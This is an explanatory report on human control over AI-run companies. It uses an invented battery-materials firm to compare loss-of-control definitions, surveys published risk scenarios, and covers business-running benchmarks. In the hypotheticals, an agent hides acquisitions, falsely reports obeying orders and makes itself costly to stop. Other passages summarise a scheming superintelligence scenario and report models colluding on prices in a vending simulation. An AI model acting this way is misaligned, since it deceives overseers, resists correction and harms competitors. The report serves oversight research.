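# Keeping human control over companies run by AI as they hire, build and acquire resources

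## What it means for people to control a company run by AI

An AI-run firm is a company in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending orders or payments, without a person approving each one. Such a firm can change the physical world without robots or break-ins because, like any company, it can pay people, lease land and order machines. Keeping it under human control is partly a task for AI developers, but much of the work falls to the owners, banks, registrars, permitting offices and courts that have long dealt with companies.

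In an invented example, Ruth Pell owns Larkmoor Materials LLC, a small Delaware company that makes cathode powder, the active material in the positive electrode of a lithium-ion battery. Larkmoor rents one plant and employs eleven people. Pell set up an AI agent to run the company, gave it access to the bank account and email, and told it to raise output and stay profitable. For some months the agent buys lithium salts, sells powder and schedules shifts. Then it leases the field next to the plant and hires contractors to build a second production line there. When the price of lithium rises, it starts looking for a stake in a mine. A competent human manager might do any of this, and none of it is illegal. It is less clear whether Pell still controls Larkmoor by the time the agent bids for a stake in the mine.

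### Owning, managing and controlling

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The lease on the field belongs to Larkmoor rather than to Pell, and it would stay with Larkmoor if she sold the company. Delaware is considering a new form for AI-managed firms, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which its backers described in Fortune (2026) as a separate legal entity that can hold property and go to court in its own name. Unlike an ordinary company, an AIC would do these things at the direction of an AI agent.

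Larkmoor is a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible US business form whose owners are called members. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2026), an LLC's debts are its own, and a member does not owe them merely because she is a member. If Larkmoor cannot pay its builders, they can pursue its bank balance and its kilns but not Pell's house, unless she separately agreed to guarantee the debt or did something wrong herself. The rule is the same whoever makes the decisions, but it is awkward when an agent is in charge, because the agent can commit the firm to far more than Pell put in, while she, the person best placed to watch the firm, stands to lose little more than that amount.

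Owning a company means holding a stake that comes with a share of its profits and, usually, votes. Managing it means making decisions in its name. For an overseer, controlling it means being able to make it stop or do something else. In a corner shop one person does all three, so people tend to confuse the terms.

Company law routinely separates owning a company from managing it. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives the management of a corporation to a board of directors, each of whom must be a human being. The company-law textbook on Open Casebook stresses that shareholders have no right to run the business from day to day. However, holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally dismiss a director without giving a reason, although at some corporations with staggered terms they need cause. Shareholders must also consent to some major transactions, according to the state's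 explainer, *The Delaware Way*.

LLCs have looser rules than corporations and don't need a board of humans between the owner and the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members manage the company, with votes in proportion to their share of the profits, unless their agreement provides otherwise. Pell is Larkmoor's only member and therefore its manager by default, but in practice she has handed the managing to software. A corporation could come close to the same arrangement. The Delaware Code lets others manage it "under the direction of" the board, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's own records, most of which the agent probably writes at an AI-run firm.

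### Three conditions of human control

People control an AI-run firm when they can learn what it is doing, have the legal power to change or stop it, and can do so in practice. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

Control first requires knowing what the company is doing. Suppose Larkmoor's agent exchanges several hundred messages a day about the mine and sends Pell a one-page summary each Friday. She may dismiss the agent whenever she likes, and the off switch works. But one Friday the agent writes only "exploring supply options", and Larkmoor signs a binding agreement before anyone could work out from the logs what that covers.

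Human sign-off does not guarantee knowledge either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Starbucks Korea launched a promotion for a "tank" tumbler in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan, which many Koreans read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The chief executive lost the job. These managers had the authority to stop the campaign and could easily have done so. They could also have found out about it, so the case is not a clear failure of the first condition, but it shows that signatures are weak evidence that the signers knew what they were approving.

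An owner can also lose legal power while keeping technical access, which makes the loss harder to notice. Short of cash for the second line, Pell takes on an investor, and the new LLC agreement names a separate management company as manager and gives her no right to remove it. She still reads every log and has the administrator password. She could switch the agent off, but she would have no right to, and the manager could switch it back on and sue her. The legal power now belongs to whoever runs the management company, which may not be a human.

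Owners are most likely to take the last condition for granted. Pell sees the mine bid, dislikes it and has the right to call it off. But by now the agent alone schedules the kilns, deals with the salt suppliers and runs the payroll, and the engineer who knew the process by hand left last year. If she turns the agent off, the plant stops and the wages go out late, while the builders' contract still binds Larkmoor. The payments company Klarna had a milder version of this problem. Its AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and Klarna cut back sharply on hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got worse, especially on unusual cases, and the company had to recruit people again. Klarna was able to find customer-service staff, but a firm with one specialised plant may not be able to find another kiln engineer.

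The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AIC bill still in draft in June, seems to reflect conditions like these. It would open a firm's records to audit and require prompt notice when something goes wrong. State officials could suspend or revoke permission to take part in the trial programme. The applicant would also have to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, though the oath is better evidence that someone has considered termination than that it would work. A duty to plan how the applicant would meet or transfer obligations to counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of its contracts, may be more useful, because obligations such as a lease continue after the agent is terminated. Only an organisation can apply, so Pell would have to own her AIC through another company, which would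 put her one step further from the agent.

### How others define loss of control

The most widely used definition of "loss of control" is narrow, and nothing that has happened at Larkmoor so far meets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, uses the term only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". A footnote further limits the report's discussion to AI systems that actively undermine control, and excludes people's over-reliance on AI.

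Because the definition says "anyone's" control, Larkmoor does not meet it if a bank can freeze its account or a court can put someone else in charge of its property, however helpless Pell may be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends this narrowness on the ground that catastrophic incidents need different treatment and urgency from merely worrying ones. That seems right for people who plan for national emergencies, but the definition is too narrow for Pell's bank, because an event that met it would be well past the point where a bank could help. A bank can still use the review's list of factors that affect the risk, which includes an AI system's permissions, such as initiating financial transactions and opening accounts. An owner has to grant permissions of that kind on the first day for the agent to run a company at all.

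Chin and colleagues begin from the other end and ask what control is before asking how people lose it. Their answer is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come true anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) They list four requirements:

- The person or group in control can set goals, and reset them when circumstances change.
- A loop of sensing, deciding and intervening works.
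- The system has enough capacity for the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.

Their running example is a delivery company, which sets routes and bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. It is in control as long as the parcels arrive. If a driver steals the load, the company has lost control of that delivery, even though the driver still controls the truck. By the same reasoning, Pell can control the firm without approving every purchase of lithium salt, as long as it keeps serving goals that she has set and can still change.

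On this account, people can lose control even when the AI is "far below the level of superintelligence", the level at which AI outperforms humans at nearly everything. They can also lose control without the AI gaining any. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, once promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, but it did not gain any control over the airline.

One objection to this broad definition is that it covers nearly everything. The paper's own examples of lost control include a broken thermostat and a skidding truck, and a bank that intervened at every such loss would drive away its customers. The paper responds that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. For example, Pell may have lost track of purchasing but still have full control over whether Larkmoor exists next year. This distinction helps describe a firm, but it doesn't settle when an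 outsider should step in.

Other definitions fall in between. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared published definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be, whether people lose oversight or control, and whether recovery must be impossible. They proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Even a disastrous year at Larkmoor would probably count as deviation, since that category extends up to the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a formulation that fits a single company better, based on whether "the human operator"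 can still prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

A workable test for a company is that people have lost control when one or more of the three conditions has failed and they cannot readily restore it. "Readily" is deliberately vague. A password problem that a technician can fix within a few hours is not a loss of control, but a plant that nobody could run by hand for a year is. The table applies this test and the two main definitions to four possible events at Larkmoor.

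| Event at Larkmoor | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chin and colleagues | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent grants a discount Pell had forbidden; she corrects it the next day | No | Yes, at a low level | No |
| Nobody can run the kilns without the agent, and training someone would take a year | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent hides the mine bid; the bank finds it within days and Pell cancels it | No | Yes, for a time | No, if she can now see and stop the rest |
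| Copies of the agent trade on from servers that nobody can reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Three different situations

If the test shows that people have lost control, the remedy depends on how they lost it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a common distinction between passive loss, where people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors do the same, and active loss, where the AI circumvents or opposes oversight. A company run by AI could also have no owner who could lose control in the first place.

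In the passive case, Pell stops following what Larkmoor does, though nobody deceives her. The agent performs well, she checks less, and the business becomes more complicated than she can take in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control in general will emerge gradually, and this kind of drift fits that prediction. Clearer records, a weekly limit on how much the agent may sign, and an employee who can run the kilns would help her.

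The agent may instead act against Pell. If she orders it to withdraw the mine bid and it falsely reports that it has done so, more reports from it are worthless. She needs evidence that it did not write, such as the bank's statement or a phone call to the seller. But this situation can look identical to drift for months, since one would expect vague Friday summaries in both cases. An overseer who assumes drift and asks the agent for better summaries may therefore learn nothing.

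An AI-run firm may also be ownerless, meaning that no human holds legal power over it. Pell might die without heirs, or the ownership papers might lead through a string of companies and never reach a human. (Whether the law lets a company carry on without any member is a separate question.) The firm's agent may still behave perfectly well, buying salt and paying rent, but no one is left to change its instructions. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, argues that regulators assume they can identify whoever makes the decisions, hold them accountable, and reach them within a jurisdiction. An ownerless firm clearly weakens the first two assumptions. Benedict also considers jurisdiction "largely irrelevant" to such organisations, which is persuasive for software that trades on a blockchain but less so for Larkmoor, whose kilns stand in one county where an inspector can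 visit them.

### Where outsiders meet the firm

Physical growth makes a company visible, because it needs other people to get anything built. Larkmoor needs a legal form before it can sign anything, and a registrar records that form. It needs money, which usually means a bank, and contracts, each with a counterparty who can ask who is behind the offer. It needs workers, who notice when no human ever answers their questions, and a plant, which requires land and permits. It also needs raw materials, so the agent negotiates with the owners of a mine. Each of these steps gives someone outside the firm a chance to check whether Pell, or anyone, is still in control. Once the second production line earns a profit, the agent can reinvest it in a third. Larkmoor then goes back to the bank, the builders and the permitting office with more money, and Pell has more business to keep track of.

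## Deciding which failure to look for

Larkmoor's bid for the mine could be an early step toward any of several failures, and a check that catches one may miss another. If the agent is gathering resources for its own purposes, Pell should compare its reports with the bank's. If it is doing exactly what she asked, its reports will be accurate and the problem will be the target she gave it. And if Pell is quietly using firms like Larkmoor to buy up half the battery industry, she is still in control, but other people may have lost control.

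Writers on AI risk have described six main ways people could lose control of an economy run largely by AI. These are arguments and invented scenarios about whole economies, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Someone overseeing a single company can still use them, because the six differ in who loses control and who would notice first.

### An agent that gathers resources

The oldest account starts from the observation that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because money, equipment and continued operation help with almost anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set this out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. An agent trying to make cathode powder needs cash, and so does one trying to cure malaria. Both are also more likely to succeed if nobody switches them off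 or rewrites their goals.

At Larkmoor, the agent could come to seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Pell tells it to raise output and stay profitable, so it might build a cash reserve to protect output and bid for a mine to guard against price rises. Eventually, its plans might account for the possibility that Pell will cancel the bid or replace the agent. It would then have a reason to keep her uninformed, or to sign contracts that make stopping expensive.

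The agent does need to plan well, to care about results over years, and to give little weight to what Pell would say if she knew. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into premises so that readers could reject one without rejecting the rest. He gave each a rough probability, conditional on the ones before it, for the period up to 2070. ("Aligned" here means that a system does what its designers intend.)

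- 65% that people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as business strategy
- 80% that strong incentives to build them exist
- 40% that aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage
- 40% that this ends with humanity permanently disempowered
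- 95% that such an ending counts as an existential catastrophe

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are one person's judgments, but they help show where commerce affects the risk. A bank or a permitting office can do almost nothing about the first three premises, but it matters at the fourth and fifth, which concern whether a system that seeks power gets any.

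Buying things is a poor early sign of this failure, since a competent human manager would also hold cash and secure a supply of lithium. A stronger sign is that the agent acquires something no stated plan requires, or leaves an acquisition out of its reports. A second bank account that never appears in the Friday summary should worry Pell more than a large, openly declared bid.

A well-known gap in the argument is that it shows what would be useful to an agent with a certain kind of goal, but not which goals training produces. An agent that has learned to seek its owner's approval, for example, might count a hidden purchase as a failure. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wrote that a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also wrote that developers train systems by gradually adjusting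 versions that already work, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to scheme. He thought influence-seeking was quite plausible as a default but did not know how often it would appear.

### Targets that drift from what people want

The first part of Christiano's essay describes a failure that doesn't require AI systems to scheme. He starts from the premise that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell whether they have prevented any, and an investor can check her wealth on paper more easily than her effective control over resources. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies against a score, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

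Suppose Larkmoor's agent puts off relining a kiln, because the cost would lower this year's profit and the damage will show up later. Pell notices and adds maintenance to its targets. Next the agent ships powder that passes the buyers' acceptance test but wears out early in finished batteries, so she adds product returns. Each fix works, but each requires her to understand the business well enough to see what the last target missed, and Larkmoor is growing faster than her understanding of it. The company's value on paper has doubled, but she can't take any money out because the agent has put it all into the second line.

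Christiano expects people to keep up with this for a while by improving the measures. Later, that work becomes too complicated for people to do unaided, and they hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error. By the end, companies make much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while advisers persuade shareholders that they are having an effect on the world. There may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time.

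The second part of the essay returns to influence-seeking systems. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, these systems can gain influence by seeming straightforward, so they would begin by being useful and inconspicuous. One of Christiano's examples of an early failure is an automated corporation that runs off with the money. He also points out that overseers who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one as a warning. This is a problem for banks and inspectors.

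To catch the drift early, someone needs data that the firm does not produce. If profits rise while an independent laboratory's test results get worse, or while the county receives more complaints, that would be a reason to review the targets.

One objection is that companies have always chased numbers, and owners and regulators have coped by changing the numbers. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like ordinary lobbying and conflicts between owners and managers. His case therefore depends on human reasoning falling behind and on people having no AI they can trust to check for them. The objection seems strong for one plant with an attentive owner, but it is weaker for a regulator with thousands of such firms to watch, who would have to automate the watching.

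### Companies that trade mostly with one another

A regulator might find nothing seriously wrong at any single firm, yet people could still lose control of the firms as a group. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen. In its scenario, competing software companies sell tools that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that make heavy use of these tools negotiate faster and win more business, so others follow. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without input from any company outside it.

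Human institutions then lose control of the web of companies. Banks are too slow for its deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms are serving people or only appeasing them. Competition law is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who are getting wonderful goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are bad for them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to stop. The factories gradually use up farmland and drinking water.

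Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler soon catches up. Similarly, if a court dissolved Larkmoor, a competitor would buy its kilns.

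In a faster version, the organisations run as software on a blockchain. Five exist after thirty days and dozens after sixty. Within six months they have deals with mining and construction companies for raw materials and large, well-defended facilities. One buys controlling stakes in property companies and starts building free houses, which pleases the public and makes regulators reluctant to act. Even in this version, the software first acts in the physical world through contracts with human firms, whose staff could have asked who was buying.

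The story doesn't explain why the owners would lose the proceeds. Competition may force Pell to delegate, but a fully automated firm can close deals at full speed and still pay her a dividend. Critch's ending depends on the companies' real objectives being an opaque product of training, only loosely described as maximising production, which is much the same flaw that worried Christiano. The production web adds a reason why correcting one company, or one country's rules, might not be enough.

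Its first sign is hard to see from inside any one firm. Larkmoor's lithium supplier, its builder and its biggest customer might each have put an agent in charge, so that no human at any of the four companies has read the contracts between them. To Pell, all three would look like satisfactory business partners. A bank or tax office that handles many such firms could measure how much of their trade is with one another and check whether payments are leaving the banking system.

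### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from companies to the state and culture. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and shopping choices, but more because these institutions have always needed human work. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Households earn money because firms need their labour, and firms then make what households want to buy.

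If AI does the work, that loop weakens. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI-run industry rather than from citizens, and the paper compares them to oil states, which can listen to citizens less because they tax them less. The automated systems that replace soldiers and officials might not refuse orders as people can. Companies also have money to lobby for rules that favour more automation.

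The paper lists several pressures that push firms along this path. Close human oversight makes a company slower than its competitors. Copying an AI system is cheaper than training a person, and employers face rules on wages and safety that have few equivalents for software. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. Larkmoor has already done this by not training a replacement for the engineer who could run the kilns by hand.

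Fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose the government taxes AI-run firms and pays everyone an income. People can then afford to live, but they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run industry outbids them for land and energy and they can no longer meet basic needs. Growth figures would look excellent in the relative case and might even in the absolute one.

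For early signs, the paper suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount that AI spends unsupervised. At a single firm, the spending should be fairly easy to measure, because a bank could add up the payments that no person approved. But this figure may make oversight look more effective than it is. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that oversight can fail even when people could have stepped in, because they fear liability or respond slowly to a problem they correctly identified.

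The paper's critics mostly focus on who would receive the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that people might stop earning wages but argues that some of them will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. An owner can also let an agent make money without oversight and still keep the profits, so competition gives her no reason to hand over the company itself. The likely result would be extreme inequality among humans. The notes offer a rough guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

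This is probably the strongest objection, but it assumes that owners keep what they own. Beren Millidge disputes that in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). England's landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, because the growth was in assets that other people held. The objection also assumes that every firm has a human owner, but the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that existing company law does not guarantee this.

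The economist Tyler Cowen raised different doubts in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), his Marginal Revolution reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He asked when humans had ever been in control, and saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against them. He expects many competing systems with plenty of human owners. His point about control is fair, since nobody steers an economy today. But *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't rely on collusion. It argues that separate firms and governments could disempower humans by following their own incentives, with no coordination among AI systems.

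Another doubt is how easily machines replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use, divided by the percentage change in the price of labour relative to capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. He reports that most estimates are well below 1.

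That difference determines who gains as machines accumulate. Suppose the amount of equipment per worker rises by 10%. At an elasticity of 2, the return on equipment falls by about 5% relative to wages, so the owners' total income rises by roughly 5% relative to the workers' (1.10 × 0.95 ≈ 1.05). At an elasticity of 0.5, the relative return falls by about 17%, so the owners' income falls by about 9% relative to the workers' (1.10 × 0.83 ≈ 0.91). On the usual estimates, more machines make workers scarcer and better paid. But those estimates come from machines that needed people to run them, so they can't settle what happens when AI runs the machines too, which is the question Kulveit and colleagues are asking. A sustained fall in labour's share of income, after a century near 60%, would be evidence that the old estimates no longer hold.

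Economists can doubt the mechanism and still expect AI to change a great deal. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) covers a joint statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the statement's short, vague wording, and the signatories did not endorse any particular account of lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds the objection that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress if voters revolted or firms ran out of customers.

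### Governments that remove the obstacles

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, governments help AI-run industry expand instead of interrupting it. A fictional American company has built an AI system that is far more capable than any human and is secretly misaligned. By 2028 the system advises most senior officials. It warns the US military that China is building terrible new weapons, and China's system gives the same warning about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules.

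People build the first factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay and take instructions from the AI through phones and smart glasses. The factories make some weapons and consumer goods, but most of their output is more manufacturing capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. When the zones fill up, governments around the world readily open new ones, because early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030 the industry gets permission to expand into places where people live, and not long afterwards the AI kills nearly everyone.

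This scenario is useful to a permitting office because the AI hardly ever evades a permit and instead asks for exemptions and gets them. The scenario deliberately avoids giving the AI magical powers of persuasion, and claims it would still be plausible if the AI were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Not all rules are lifted, and new medicines still move through the US drug regulator at a pace the scenario describes as excruciatingly slow. The exemptions go to the industries that governments think they need to beat a rival.

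The scenario's main weakness as a forecast is that it depends on a long chain of specific events. These include a system that hides its aims from everyone able to stop it, a close race between two countries, and officials who ignore a leaked warning. The scenario presents its details as tentative and includes a second ending in which people slow down and stay in charge. But much of the industrial part could happen without a deceptive superintelligence. Governments already create special economic zones and speed up permits for favoured industries, and they could do the same for AI-run firms at the request of the firms' human owners.

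An early sign would be an exemption from land, safety or environmental rules for AI-directed factories, especially if the case for it relies on an AI system's own analysis of a foreign threat. A county official may be unable to refuse a national exemption but can at least record which rules it removed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a later proposal, from the group behind the scenario, to remove the race that makes these exemptions attractive. The US and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and keep all chips in data centres that both sides can audit.

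### An owner who keeps control

So far this report has assumed that the humans at the top lose control, but *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) considers the case in which they keep it and use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs and will obey one person, that check disappears. The systems might be openly loyal to a leader, or their developers might have built in a loyalty that buyers never discover.

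Applied to industry, the argument shows a limit of the three conditions of human control. Suppose an investor buys Larkmoor and forty other AI-run plants that together supply most of a country's batteries. The investor reads every log, has every legal right and can stop any plant within the hour, so by those conditions nobody has lost control of any firm. Yet the public may have lost an important protection, because Larkmoor's eleven employees could once have walked out over an order they thought was wrong, and the automated plants have no employees who could do so.

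The industrial version of the argument is less convincing than the political one because wealth is not the same as force. A government with working police and courts can still seize a battery factory. To take over a country, the investor would need influence over the military or the state, which a head of government or a leading AI developer is more likely to have. Controlling an industry matters more if it makes weapons or if the government cannot function without its output.

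The plotters' control may also be less secure than they think. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a seizure makes it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to rely on the AI systems to carry it out and can't easily have other people monitor them. A coup that begins with an obedient AI could therefore end in the resource-gathering failure, with very few people left who could intervene.

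The sign to look for is many AI-run firms in the same essential industry with the same beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls them. Nothing unusual would appear in Pell's logs, but ownership records and merger reviews might reveal the pattern if they trace the firms back to that person.

### If AI spreads like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this is a good basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, both of which took decades to change nearly everything. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after rebuilding their factories around them.

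Narayanan's slides on the argument distinguish between inventing a method, making products, and the later stages in which people adopt the products and adapt their work to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful. An agent may do very well on a business exam and still have to wait for Larkmoor's insurer to decide whether to cover a plant run by software.

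Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most weakens the other accounts where they rely on competition. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, supposes that firms with less human oversight will beat firms with more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that people will spend more and more of their work supervising it. If they are right, careless firms will lose. Klarna decided to start hiring people again after its AI assistant disappointed customers, which is a small example in their favor.

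*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because effects could arrive gradually at first and quickly later. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect the later acceleration. A more specific objection is that an AI-run firm can skip part of the delay. Electricity took effect slowly in large part because old factories had to reorganise, and a company that starts with an agent in charge has nothing to reorganise. It still has to deal with insurers, builders and inspectors who work at their usual speed. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right to expect gradual effects over the next few years for companies that make physical things in many industries, unless governments deliberately remove those delays.

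Their claim is about adoption, so better AI models alone would not refute it. Evidence against it would look more like AI-run firms with little supervision growing faster than well-supervised competitors for several years, without a matching rise in expensive mistakes.

### Where to look first

An overseer can begin checking before deciding which account is true. Pell can first compare the agent's reports with the bank's statement and the mine owner's copy of the offer. If they agree, she can ask whether the firm is doing well on anything she does not measure. Both checks are easy enough for an owner to do, but neither would detect a production web or a secret buyer of forty plants.

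Detecting those failures takes someone who can see many firms at once. A bank can look for clusters of AI-run clients that mostly pay each other, and a registrar can check whether the same person is behind them. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to detect, because it could happen while every firm passes every check, and it would show up only in national statistics. The table lists who would lose control in each failure and which check is most likely to help.

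| Account | Who loses control | First visible sign | Check that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering (Omohundro, Bostrom) | The firm's owner, then everyone else | Assets or accounts that no stated plan requires, or that the agent's reports omit | Bank and counterparty records that the agent did not write |
| Drifting targets (Christiano) | Owners, customers and regulators, slowly | Profits rise while independent tests or outside complaints get worse | Product tests, inspections and audits by outsiders |
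| Production web (Critch) | The public and the firms' own boards | AI-run firms trade mainly with one another and move payments out of banks | Banks' and tax offices' data on many firms, and rules that several countries share |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Workers and citizens, perhaps eventually owners | Unsupervised AI spending rises and labour's share of income falls | National statistics, tax policy and limits on what AI may own |
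| AI 2027 | Governments, then everyone else | Exemptions from land and safety rules for AI-directed industry | Permit decisions that a national exemption cannot quietly override |
| Seizure of power (Davidson and colleagues) | The public, while an owner keeps control | One beneficial owner behind many AI-run firms in an essential industry | Ownership registers, merger review and control of military suppliers |

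## Testing whether an AI can run a business

Most of the failures writers on AI risk describe require an agent that can run a business well for years. An agent that forgets its own orders can still waste Ruth Pell's money, but it is unlikely to build up an industrial group that she cannot get back. How much she should worry about Larkmoor depends partly on how well AI agents can run a business. Researchers have tested this, first with simulated businesses and then with real ones.

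People helped in all of the real businesses, which makes the results easy to misread. They put up the money, signed the lease, approved purchases or stepped in when the agent got into trouble. A profit made with that help is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone. The help is also worth studying, because each time people helped, they could have refused.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run organisations, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Each AI model goes through the simulation five times, and its score is the average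 amount of money it has at the end.

One run takes about 2,000 turns, each a step in which the agent acts and sees the result. The other tests on a May 2026 Andon Labs slide (published by AI Engineer, 2026) take 175 turns or fewer. A longer run is more likely to include a rare mistake. If an agent makes a serious mistake at random on one turn in a thousand, it has about an 84% chance of getting through 175 turns without one (0.999^175), but only about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000.

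Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. It calculated this from roughly $206 a day over 302 days, rather than from a person's score in the game. According to Epoch AI, even the top models earn a small fraction of that amount. Scores change with each new model, so an overseer should look up the score for the exact model a firm uses.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a contest that summer among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models ran machines on the same busy street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182. That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimate, but the comparison is rough because the machines were competing for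 customers.

The emails may matter more to an overseer than the money, because they show the models starting to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real competitors who coordinated prices like this could face prosecution. The score counts a dollar from price-fixing the same as a dollar from careful buying, so an agent could rise in the ranking by doing things that would get Larkmoor sued.

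Vending-Bench is a cleaner test of unaided work than any real shop so far, because nobody helps the agent during a run. Its weakness is that a vending machine needs little long-term investment.

### A simulated amusement park

Investment is the main difficulty in Mini Amusement Parks, a game from the startup Skyfall AI. The player manages a park on a 20-by-20 grid and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic. Simulated guests then spend the day there. The easy game lasts 50 days. The medium game lasts 100 and requires the player to pay for research before building better rides, so it rewards planning ahead. The score is the park's final value, which is mostly its cash plus what its rides and shops would sell for.

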